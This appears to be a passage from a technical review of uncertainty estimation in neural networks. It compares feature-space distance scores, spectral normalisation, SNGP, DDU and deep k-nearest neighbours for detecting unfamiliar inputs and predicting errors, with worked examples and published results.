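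No score performs best on every test. On a CIFAR-10 network, Sun, Ming and colleagues' score failed to flag 29% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis score. On images of house numbers, however, the Mahalanobis score did better, missing 9% compared with 28%. Müller and Hein report that Mahalanobis distance on scaled features outperforms the cosine-based methods. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best choice depends on how the network arranges its training data. Scores that compare an input with class averages do better when each class gathers tightly around its own average.

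### Why closeness in feature space should matter

Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, give a mathematical reason for measuring density in feature space. Suppose the read-out multiplies the features by a matrix W and a softmax turns the resulting class scores into probabilities f(x). For two inputs x₁ and x₂, the class scores differ by W(h(x₁) − h(x₂)), whose length is at most ‖W‖ × ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch any vector. The softmax is smooth and can stretch the difference by at most some fixed factor λ. Therefore

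‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ λ × ‖W‖ × ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖.

Inputs that are close in feature space must get similar outputs. For example, if λ is 1, ‖W‖ is 5 and the features of two inputs are 0.02 apart, their lists of output probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

Closeness in pixels doesn't give this assurance, because the same inequality for pixels would have to include the largest factor by which h can stretch a difference between images, and that factor can be enormous. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues point to adversarial examples, which are images whose pixels have been changed only slightly but which get a very different output.

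The inequality depends on both the length and direction of the feature vectors, so it doesn't carry over directly to cosine similarity or to distances between scaled vectors. Two inputs whose feature vectors have the same direction but different lengths can get different probabilities. The bound is also useful only for small feature distances. Two lists of probabilities can never be more than √2 apart, so when ‖W‖ is 5, the bound gives no information about the outputs for feature distances above about 0.28.

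A more serious gap is that similar outputs need not be correct. If a new slide has almost the same features as a training slide that shows a tumour, the network will classify both as showing a tumour, even if the new slide has none. The inequality contains no term for the true label, so concluding that the output is probably correct also requires assuming that inputs with similar features usually have the same true label. That assumption fails if the network maps inputs that differ in an important way to nearly the same point, which researchers call feature collapse.

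Sun, van Breugel and colleagues' own method accounts for errors near familiar data. They set aside labelled validation examples and estimate a separate density for those the network got wrong. An input in a region with many such errors is suspect even if it is close to plenty of training data. The method needs the validation labels because these errors can't be identified from distance alone.

In *A Latent Space Metric for Enhancing Prediction Confidence in Earth Observation Data*, Pitsiorlas, Tsantalidou and colleagues (2024) compared three distances on one task, which helps test whether feature distance tracks errors better in practice. Their model used satellite and terrain data to predict the number of mosquitoes caught in traps in Italy and Germany in 2021, after training on the years 2010 to 2020.

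| Distance measured between | Correlation with error, Italy | Correlation with error, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Map positions | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Raw inputs | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Learned features | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The advantage of learned features is large, but the comparison may overstate it. The feature distance counted only training examples that the model had fitted with below-average error, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues describe no such filter for the other two. In Germany, the average error was 5 mosquitoes for the nearest fifth of test cases and 780 for the farthest fifth. A gap that wide suggests that the near cases were mostly traps that caught few mosquitoes, where a large error is unlikely regardless of distance.

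### Pizzochero and Ratti's two hospitals

*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) applies a feature-space distance to a distinction from the philosophy of science, between predicting a fact and accommodating it. On the definition the paper adopts from Roger White, a theory accommodates a fact if its creators built it to yield that fact, and predicts the fact otherwise. Many philosophers think successful predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodated facts do.

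Pizzochero and Ratti argue that most correct outputs of machine learning models, though called predictions, are closer to accommodations, even on inputs the model has never seen. They reason that training selects a model for the patterns in its data, and new inputs usually contain many of the same patterns. On their view, a correct output on a new slide from the training hospital is an accommodation, while a correct output on a slide from another hospital is a mixture of accommodation and prediction.

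Nobody can inspect these patterns directly, so Pizzochero and Ratti use feature-space position as a stand-in. Their score is the mean distance to the k nearest training examples, on features of length 1, divided by √2:

S(x) = (‖z(x) − z₁‖ + … + ‖z(x) − z_k‖) / (k√2).

The features in the tissue network are never negative, so the angle between two feature vectors of length 1 is at most 90° and the distance between them is at most √2. S therefore ranges from 0, when the input coincides with its neighbours, to 1, when it is at right angles to all of them. With a single neighbour, S = 0.11 corresponds to an angle of about 9° between the neighbour and the input, and S = 0.19 to about 15°.

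They trained a small image network, ResNet18, from random weights to detect breast cancer metastases in patches of lymph node tissue. The patches came from two Dutch hospitals that prepare and stain their slides differently, with ten slides from each. The network trained only on patches from Radboud University Medical Center. Over five training runs, it separated metastatic from healthy tissue with an average AUROC of 0.98 on held-out Radboud slides and 0.94 on all 34,904 patches from the other hospital, Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital. These AUROCs are for the network's diagnosis, not for S. Random changes of brightness and colour during training probably helped the network cope with the new stain.

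For one of these networks, Pizzochero and Ratti computed S for the new hospital's patches. At k = 10, the median was 0.11 for correct outputs and 0.19 for incorrect ones. Nine in ten correct outputs scored below 0.21, and none scored above 0.36. Errors tend to lie farther out, but the two groups overlap a good deal. A cut-off at 0.19 would reject a little over a tenth of the correct outputs and accept half of the errors.

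Correct outputs from the new hospital are about as close to the training data as correct outputs from the old one. Their median S is 0.10 at k = 1 and 0.19 at k = 1,000, compared with 0.10 and 0.18 for the old hospital. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as further evidence that success at the new hospital is largely accommodation. It is also helpful that S hardly differs between the hospitals on these patches, because the outputs are correct. The comparison excludes incorrect outputs, so it doesn't show that the new hospital's patches as a whole are equally close to the training data.

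Among correct outputs, S has a rank correlation of −0.85 with the network's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it picks. Confidence stays near 1 up to an S of about 0.15 and then falls steadily. The layout of the feature space may explain much of this correlation. The training patches form two arcs, one for each class, with an almost empty gap between them. A patch in the gap is far from the training data and probably also close to the boundary between the classes, so it would have both a high S and low confidence.

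Confidence needs no extra computation, so S is worth computing only if it catches errors that confidence misses. Pizzochero and Ratti don't test this, but Ramalho and Miranda did on ImageNet. Mean neighbour distance identified errors with an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.844 for confidence. A small network that received both, along with whether the neighbours' labels matched the output, reached 0.862.

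To check that the result isn't specific to a small network, Pizzochero and Ratti tested ESM-2, a protein model from Meta with 650 million parameters. They took 300 proteins added to a public database in 2026, at least five years after the model's training data ends, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and had the model fill them in. They used 10,000 older sequences as a stand-in for the huge training set. The median S for the 5,583 correct outputs was 0.17 at k = 10, and the highest was 0.43. Using the full training set could only bring the neighbours closer and lower these scores.

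This supports their view that new proteins tend to resemble old ones, but it doesn't test whether S can warn of errors. They give no scores for incorrect outputs, and they compute S for a whole protein, so a right and a wrong guess within the same protein get the same score. It is also hard to judge how close 0.17 is without a comparison, such as the score of a scrambled sequence.

Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that successes far from the training data are unlikely and, when they occur, "hard to tell apart from sheer luck". If an input shares no patterns with the training data, nothing in the training connects it to the right answer. They consider the objection that the same reasoning would turn Einstein's prediction of the bending of starlight into an accommodation. They reply that principles that did not come from the data, such as the equivalence principle, also guided the choice of general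 relativity, whereas the choice of a network's weights depends almost entirely on data.

The claim about luck is convincing for a single output. With two equally common classes, a guess is right half the time, so one correct diagnosis on a remote patch is weak evidence that the network can handle such patches. But if the network were right on 90 of 100 remote patches, luck would be a very poor explanation, since guessing would get about 50 right, plus or minus 5. Pizzochero and Ratti could answer that the patches must then share patterns with the training data. In that case, S would have failed to measure what they intended, and a hospital that rejected outputs with a high S would discard correct diagnoses.

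## How a network separates similar inputs and merges different ones

A distance between features can register only the differences that h has kept, and it exaggerates any that h has enlarged. A two-sided bound describes how far h can do either. For any two inputs x and x′,

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′),

where d is a distance in input space and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. Mathematicians call a function with both limits *bi-Lipschitz*. If L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 3, two inputs that are 10 apart have features between 5 and 30 apart.

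When L₁ is close to zero, very different inputs can have almost identical features, which makes feature collapse possible. When L₂ is very large, a tiny change to the input can move the features a long way. Ordinary training puts no useful limit on either constant.

### A harmless merger and a harmful one

For example, the feature extractor h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.01x₂) leaves the first number unchanged and shrinks the second to a hundredth, so L₁ is 0.01 and L₂ is 1. Suppose all the training data lie within 1 unit of the origin and a new input arrives at (0, 50). The input is 50 units from the origin, but its features, (0, 0.5), are only 0.5 units from it, closer than those of many training examples.

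Suppose also that the read-out returns the first feature, so the output is 0. If the right answer is x₁, the output is correct and the merging did no harm. But the right answer might be x₁ + x₂²/100. The second term never exceeds 0.01 within the training data, so ignoring x₂ adds almost nothing to the training error. At (0, 50) that term is 25, so the output is badly wrong.

The new input has the same position in both input space and feature space in the two cases. A cut-off on input distance rejects both outputs and a cut-off on feature distance accepts both, so each rule is right in one case. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how the answer depends on x₂, and the training data contain almost no information about that.

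Mahalanobis distance undoes this shrinkage because it scales each direction by the variance of the training features. Those features hardly vary along the second direction, so 0.5 is a very large number of standard deviations, the same number as 50 in input space. The rescaling can't help if h drops x₂ altogether, and it helps less when variation from other sources falls in the same direction and hides what little remains of x₂.

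Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, explain why training tends to produce an h of this kind. A classifier lowers its training loss by pushing the classes farther from the boundary between them. It does this by stretching the few directions that separate the classes, so the other directions shrink in comparison. This doesn't lower accuracy on familiar inputs, so measuring that accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

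*Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* (Franchi, Yu et al., 2022) illustrates the last point with two small networks that separate two crescents of points. Both reach about 99% accuracy, but the crescents overlap in a plot of the first network's features and not in a plot of the second's. The first plot exaggerates the merging, because it shows only two dimensions and a network that classifies 99% of the points correctly must keep the crescents apart in some direction.

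### Keeping distances through many layers

The usual way to raise L₁ relies on *residual connections*. A residual block computes a correction g(x) and adds it to its input, so it returns x + g(x). If g never stretches a difference by more than a factor α, with α below 1, the correction can't cancel the input:

‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α) × ‖x − x′‖.

By the same reasoning, the block stretches a difference by at most 1 + α. Over n consecutive blocks the factors multiply, giving L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ. Without a limit on g, a block could learn g(x) = −x along some direction and erase all differences along it.

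*Spectral normalisation* limits how much a weight matrix can stretch vectors. The matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. At each training step, the software estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, scales the whole matrix down until the norm equals c. For example, if the norm is 3 and c is 0.9, it multiplies every weight by 0.3. An older method adds a penalty on the network's gradients to the training loss, but it slows training and can make it unstable.

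The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. These are the constants for twelve blocks:

| α per block | L₁ | L₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 0.000000000001 | 2,200 |

Only the first row rules out a collapse like the one in the example above, but a block with α = 0.1 can barely change its input, so the network can't learn much. The proof also requires as many features as input numbers, whereas an image network may reduce 3,072 input numbers to 512 features. Liu and colleagues accept that strict preservation is impossible and probably undesirable, and they choose c by testing values on validation data.

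In practice, people set the limit α high. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, uses a limit of 6, for which the proof gives no lower bound. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes dividing each matrix by its norm, which sets α to 1, and credits this with preventing feature collapse. But at α = 1 the lower bound, (1 − α)ⁿ, is zero. Any protection these settings give must come from how trained networks usually behave, and only experiments can measure it.

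### An output layer that responds to distance

Preserving distance in the features helps little if the read-out doesn't use it. An ordinary classifier grows more confident with distance from the boundary between classes, so it is very confident about an input far beyond all the training data on either side.

Liu and colleagues replaced the read-out with a *Gaussian process*, a model that predicts from the labels of nearby training examples and becomes less certain as they get farther away. They called the combination a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. In the simplest case, with one noise-free training example at feature distance r, the variance of the prediction is

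1 − exp(−r²).

The Gaussian process's variance is 0 at the example itself, 0.22 at r = 0.5 and practically 1 at r = 3. The input (0, 50) has r = 0.5 after the collapse, so it would get the low variance of a fairly familiar input. If h had kept the distance of 50, the variance would have been at its maximum. The method therefore needs both the Gaussian process and an h that preserves distance.

The class scores also shrink towards zero far from all training examples, and the output approaches equal probabilities for every class. Liu and colleagues derive this behaviour from a worst-case argument. If the true labels outside the familiar region could be anything, equal probabilities minimise the largest possible loss. They admit that this is conservative, since an unfamiliar input often belongs to a known class or a closely related one. The network may well diagnose the pinker slide correctly,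 for example, but SNGP would still lower its confidence if the stain moved the features.

An exact Gaussian process compares every training example with every other, which is too slow for large data sets. SNGP approximates it with 1,024 fixed random features. It runs the network only once per input, while an ensemble runs several separately trained networks and averages their outputs.

On toy data in two dimensions, an ensemble of ten networks stayed confident far from the training points, and SNGP became uncertain there, much as an exact Gaussian process does. On real data Liu and colleagues tested each part alone. The figures are AUROCs for recognising unfamiliar inputs, not errors:

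| Training data and unfamiliar data | Plain network | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian process only | Both (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| Chatbot requests, requests outside its services | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| DNA from 10 kinds of bacteria, from 60 others | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

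For the photographs, nearly all of the improvement came from the output layer. The gap between 0.835 and 0.846 is smaller than the variation between training runs, about 0.02. Spectral normalisation made a clearer difference for text and DNA. Accuracy on the photographs hardly changed, so a worse classifier did not cause the added uncertainty.

### Density on regularised features

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layer was necessary. Their method, DDU, keeps the ordinary output layer and trains a residual network with spectral normalisation. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and treats a new input as unfamiliar if it has low density under all of them. DDU is similar to the Mahalanobis method, but it gives each class its own covariance matrix and regularises the features during training.

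DDU uses a second score for ambiguity, the entropy of the output probabilities, which is high when the network spreads probability across several classes. Mukhoti and colleagues tested both scores on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data. Entropy identified the ambiguous digits but took almost any value on the clothing. Density separated the clothing from the digits but not the ambiguous digits from the clear ones. A user who wants to abstain on both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs therefore needs both scores.

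The same test shows feature collapse. The densities of clothing and digits overlapped in VGG-16 and LeNet, two older kinds of network without residual connections, but not in a residual network with spectral normalisation. The networks differ in more than their regularisation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the normalisation.

With a network trained on CIFAR-10, DDU distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.940 for SNGP, 0.944 for the plain network's entropy and 0.977 for an ensemble of five. On the harder task of distinguishing CIFAR-100 images, DDU scored 0.913, SNGP 0.911 and the ensemble 0.921. Liu and colleagues had measured a 0.014 lead for SNGP over a plain network on house numbers, but that lead disappeared in this test, which another group ran. Differences that small are not a good reason to choose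 one method over another.

### How the remedies stand now

Both methods are still in use. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, with quality close to an ensemble's for a fraction of the computation. The weakness it gives for SNGP is that you can't tell from one network where others that fit the same data equally well would disagree with it.

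Recent applications have had mixed results. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained networks on images of blood cells or protein deposits, then tested them on images from other collections. The plain network remained overconfident on these, while SNGP gave more even probabilities. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) predicts which starting positions keep a particle in an accelerator on a stable path. For one accelerator setting, a variant of SNGP was uncertain along the boundary of the stable region, where mistakes are likely. DDU was accurate overall but unexpectedly uncertain inside the stable region, so abstaining where its density was low would have discarded good predictions.

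Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs of 13 real data tables, on subjects such as concrete strength and bicycle hire, and generated artificial answers from known families of functions, so they could calculate each model's expected error at each point, beyond unavoidable noise. That error is much closer to what a user wants to know than whether an input came from a different collection.

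Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between a method's uncertainty and this expected error ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. A version of SNGP that allows for varying noise reached 0.65 and was one of the two best. Deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but does not regularise them, reached 0.38.

Those two methods also differ in their output layers, so Wizgall and colleagues ran a more direct check by adding spectral normalisation to eight other neural-network methods. As a control, they tried strong weight decay, a general penalty on large weights. Normalisation made the features follow local input distances more closely, while weight decay had little effect. In four methods that derive uncertainty from a single network's features, normalisation raised the correlation between uncertainty and expected error by 0.10 to 0.11, and weight decay raised it by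 at most half as much. Ensembles and similar methods did not improve, presumably because their uncertainty comes from disagreement between networks.

This is good evidence that feature collapse makes uncertainty estimates worse and that spectral normalisation reduces it, even at limits the proof does not cover. The networks had at most four residual blocks, and the inputs were tables with 4 to 21 columns, where distance between inputs tends to be meaningful. Whether the gain carries over to large image networks remains open.

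Preserving distance isn't enough to detect a new kind of input that lies as close to the training data as familiar inputs do. In a further test, Wizgall and colleagues trained models on the chemistry of white wines and used the models' uncertainty to pick out red ones. SNGP scored an AUROC of 0.976, but almost any distance measure did as well, because red wines lie far from white ones. When they kept only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data, SNGP fell to 0.547, little better than guessing, and an ensemble did best, at 0.666. A classifier trained on both colours still separated these wines with an AUROC of 0.954, so their chemistry differed even though their distances from the training data didn't.

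### Which distance is worth keeping?

The bound preserves whichever input distance is chosen, and for images that is normally the distance between pixel values. By this measure, slightly dimming a small photograph can change it more than blotting out an eye or a wheel. In the earlier example, the distances were 554 for dimming and 520 for blotting. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, the dimmed photograph's features must move by at least 277, although nothing of interest has changed, while the blotted photograph's features may move by as little as 260. The bound therefore forces the network to stay sensitive to brightness and gives no priority to meaningful details such as the eye.

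Franchi and colleagues argue that there is little point in preserving Euclidean distance, because it measures similarity poorly in spaces with very many dimensions. They also raise practical objections, including that spectral normalisation ties a network to one fixed image size, which is awkward for labelling every pixel of a large street scene.

Liu and colleagues anticipated the first objection. Adding "not" to a sentence changes the text slightly and the meaning greatly, while a paraphrase can do the reverse. They reply that a bound relative to surface distance still implies a looser bound relative to distance in meaning. If two inputs differ in meaning by ten times their surface distance, for example, the guaranteed minimum relative to meaning is a tenth of L₁. This is mathematically correct, but L₁ was already tiny for a deep network, and a tenth of it is very little. Their experiments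 are a better argument, because spectral normalisation did help on the chatbot requests, where surface distance often differs from distance in meaning.

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, go further and argue that a small L₂ can cause collapse. They cite a theorem that a function's outputs cluster more tightly around their mean when the function stretches distances less. But the theorem is about absolute spread, whereas collapse means that unfamiliar inputs move closer to familiar ones relative to that spread. If h halves every distance, for example, every ranking by distance stays the same.

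Franchi and colleagues prefer to train a set of reference points in feature space, called prototypes, and to describe each input by its similarity to them. An extra loss pushes the prototypes apart. The method works with any type of network, but a layer of prototypes on top of the feature extractor h can't recover a difference that h has removed. The layer therefore helps only if training through it changes h.

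Preserving irrelevant differences can also make a network less accurate. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) trained networks on plain handwritten digits and tested them on coloured ones. Networks with the two-sided constraint made more mistakes. Colour had never varied in training, so a network forced to preserve colour differences could not learn that they were irrelevant. The constraint did reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, and it improved the recognition of unfamiliar data on easy tasks, but it brought no significant improvement on CIFAR-100 or images of lymph node tissue.

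This creates a tradeoff for the tissue network. If h preserves stain colour, a slide from the second hospital has unfamiliar features and triggers the alarm, but the network is also more likely to make an error on it. Some of the errors the alarm catches would not have happened if h had discarded stain colour. Catching these errors would still raise the score's AUROC, a problem that Jaeger and colleagues warned about.

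It may be better to teach the network which differences matter. Data augmentation does this by training on altered copies of each image, such as rotated ones, with the label unchanged. When Liu and colleagues added augmentation to their CIFAR-10 networks, spectral normalisation no longer helped them recognise house numbers as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.978 with a Gaussian process alone and 0.976 with full SNGP, which uses both. On CIFAR-100, normalisation still raised the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.870. Charpentier and colleagues found that starting from a network trained on ImageNet, instead of training on CIFAR-100 alone, raised one method's accuracy from 76% to 82% and improved its recognition of unfamiliar data. That avoids the trade-off, at least where a large and relevant collection of images exists, but no collection covers every laboratory's dyes.

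### Tiny changes that move the features far

The upper limit matters most when someone tries to fool the network with an adversarial image, which differs from the original too slightly for a person to notice or care.

Such small changes can fool the network because they add up. Suppose one feature is the sum of all 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. An attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by one level out of 255 and lowers every other pixel by one level. This moves the picture a pixel distance of √3,072, or about 55, and raises the feature by 3,072. Random changes of one level per pixel cover the same pixel distance but mostly cancel out, so they typically change the feature by about 55 instead of 3,072.

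A low L₂ would prevent this. If L₂ were 2, a pixel distance of 55 could move the features by at most 110. But with the limit of 6 in *probly* and twelve blocks with one weight matrix each, the proven upper bound on L₂ is 7¹², or about 14 billion, so spectral normalisation at practical settings does not guarantee protection against an attack.

An adversarial image is close to the original in pixels, and a successful attack can place its features well inside the wrong class, so a cut-off on either distance would accept the output. The image can still be detected because its neighbours in pixel space and feature space have different labels.

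*Deep k-Nearest Neighbours*, which Nicolas Papernot developed with Patrick McDaniel, looks for such disagreement at every layer. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, explain the procedure. The software runs the training examples through the network and stores the output of each layer. For a new input it finds the k nearest training examples separately at each layer and collects their labels. Take a network with three layers and k = 5, and a stop sign that an attacker has altered to look like a speed limit:

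| Layer | Neighbours labelled "stop" | Neighbours labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 2 |
| Last | 0 | 5 |

Of the 15 neighbours, 7 have a label other than "stop" and 8 have a label other than "speed limit". To judge whether these counts are high, the method compares them with those from a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. For each example, it counts the neighbours whose labels differ from the example's true label. Suppose 6 out of 100 calibration signs have more than 7 such neighbours, and 4 have more than 8. Then "stop" scores 0.06 and "speed limit" scores 0.04. The method answers "stop", with a *credibility* of 0.06. This label is correct, but the low credibility is still a reason to abstain.

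Papernot and Frosst tested a network on adversarial traffic signs. Its confidence was above 0.9 for most of them, though its answers were usually wrong, while the signs' credibility was mostly around 0.2. For the few signs with credibility above 0.9, the neighbours' labels usually gave the correct answer. Credibility was also low when a network trained on handwritten digits received printed letters, many of which it classified with medium or high confidence.

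These results don't include how many good answers a cut-off would reject. Credibility ranks an input against ordinary examples, so if ties are rare, rejecting everything below 0.2 also rejects up to a fifth of ordinary inputs. That may be acceptable for a tissue slide that a pathologist can look at, but it is hard to accept in a moving car. Attackers who know about the check can also design images that pass it, though they may have to alter the images more visibly.

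Comparing neighbours at every layer also offers some protection against feature collapse. Early layers usually retain details that later ones discard, so the cat-shaped cushion might have cats for neighbours at the last layer but a mixture of things at earlier ones. But the same sensitivity to detail could lower the pinker slide's credibility even if the last layer had placed it correctly, because its neighbours at the first layer may be the pinkest training slides, which have mixed labels if some show tumours and others don't.

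## Recognising unfamiliar data is not the same as predicting errors

People use the same reliability scores to settle three separate questions: whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data, whether its features are unusual, and whether the network's output is wrong. Suppose a network has learned to sort one collection of photographs into aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it receives four new images:

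| New image | Output | Different distribution? | Unusual features? | Wrong output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | cat | yes | no | yes |
| A cartoon of a cat | cat | yes | yes | no |
| A truck in thick fog, from the same collection | aeroplane | no | no | yes |
| A hairless cat, from the same collection | cat | no | yes | no |

Any two of the last three columns differ on at least two images. A user who abstained whenever the features were unusual would discard both correct outputs here and act on both errors.

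For many images, there is no agreed answer to whether they fall outside the training distribution. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears and is given an ape of a breed missing from its training data. People can reasonably disagree about whether that ape is an outlier, even though they would all agree that the output "ape" is right.

### Why feature distance misses new classes

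The dog in the table comes from an experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they used Mahalanobis distance to pick out dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', which is an example of feature collapse. Training did not require the network to tell the two animals apart, because dogs also have the traits that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, such as fur or a face.

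Li and colleagues argue that this is a fault in the whole approach, which a better distance formula would not fix. A feature distance measures how far an input's features are from those seen in training. Deciding whether the input came from a different distribution requires comparing its probability under that distribution with its probability under the training distribution, but the training data contain information only about the training distribution.

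They illustrate this with single numbers. Familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0, unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging the highest values gives 0.92, because the unfamiliar values are mostly high. But that rule depends on knowing whether the unfamiliar values lie above or below the familiar ones. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.08.

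Li and colleagues estimated how well any method could do with a given network's features. They trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on, and tested it on held-out images of both kinds. They did this for two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images were close-up textures, iNaturalist images of plants and animals, and a harder set called ImageNet-OOD, which shows objects outside the 1,000 training classes. Even this classifier made many mistakes on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues count its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as error that no feature-based method can remove. On ImageNet-OOD, the shortfall was still over 5 percentage points for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a far larger network pre-trained on internet-scale data.

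I'd treat a linear classifier's performance as a good estimate of how well a network's features can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, though it isn't a strict limit. If the unfamiliar features filled the empty middle of a ring of familiar ones, a linear classifier couldn't separate them, but the distance to the nearest training example could. Still, a linear classifier is hard to beat when it has hundreds of features and labelled examples from both groups. In the scaling test, the best of six standard scores did worse than the linear classifier for every network.

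Much of the remaining error comes from feature directions that don't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Suppose an unfamiliar input is shifted by three standard deviations in four directions and is ordinary in all the others. The shift adds 4 × 3² = 36 to its squared Mahalanobis distance, on average. For familiar inputs with Gaussian features, the squared distance over d directions has a standard deviation of √(2d). With 32 directions, this standard deviation is 8, so an increase of 36 is easy to detect and the AUROC is about 0.99. With 768 directions, the standard deviation is about 39 and the AUROC drops to about 0.74.

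Li and colleagues measured this effect by applying principal component analysis to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever worked best. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the vision transformers this closed nearly all the gap to the linear classifier.

Nobody could make this selection in practice, because it requires examples of the unfamiliar data. A selection made for one kind of unfamiliar data also does not work for others. With one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but considerably worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. Relative Mahalanobis distance is designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but it brought little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD for the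 vision transformers.

### When a missed shift does no harm

This is a strong case against using feature distance to detect new distributions. Its implications for trust depend on whether the model gets the undetected inputs wrong. It always does when they belong to new classes, so every undetected dog is also an undetected error. The network's confidence may not help either. Li and colleagues trained another small network on cars and trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

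If a second hospital's slides are pinker than the first's but the network gives both the same features, no feature distance can tell the two hospitals apart. Li and colleagues would count that as a failure, but if the diagnoses are correct, there are no errors to flag.

A detector that perfectly identifies the source of an input can still be a weak guide to errors. Suppose a hospital runs a network on 1,000 slides from its own laboratory and 1,000 from another, and the network is wrong on 50 of the hospital's slides and 150 of the outside slides. A detector that always identifies the laboratory has an AUROC of 1 for that task but only 0.64 for predicting errors, because it does not rank the slides within each group. Of the 1,000 outside slides it flags, 850 have correct outputs.

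Training a network to flag unfamiliar inputs can also cause errors. Outlier exposure trains a network on an extra collection of unrelated images, teaching it to give every class equal probability on them. When Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, it improved the detection of most new classes. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on new pictures of the ten known classes, such as corrupted images or images from other collections. They conclude that developers must decide whether a network should handle such changes or report them, and that many would prefer it to handle noisy images or images from a new hospital.

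Some of their evidence against confidence scores is weaker when the aim is to predict errors, because a score can be poor at detecting unfamiliar data and still be good at predicting errors. The usual score is the *softmax confidence*, the probability that the network gives to its chosen class. A cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks and three collections. One reason is that many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, and networks are much less confident about these. Their low confidence wrongly suggests that the photographs are unfamiliar, but it is a sensible warning of a possible error, since the network may well name the wrong object.

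### Ranking errors when the images change

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether scores designed to recognise unfamiliar data also rank errors. They trained networks on clean CIFAR images and tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. They also trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene. For one of these tests they used a driving simulator, trained the network on scenes at midday, and then lowered the sun and added rain. The figures are AUROCs for errors:

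| Score | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street photographs, corrupted | Simulator, dusk and rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence or entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

Feature density came last in every column. In the simulator it did worse than guessing, so misclassified pixels tended to lie in slightly denser regions than correctly classified ones. Yet the methods in this comparison were competitive at recognising unfamiliar data. Postels and colleagues accept that an input's position in feature space carries information about correctness, but point out that the features also contain much irrelevant information. They advise against relying purely on feature distances or densities when uncertainty estimates need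 to track errors.

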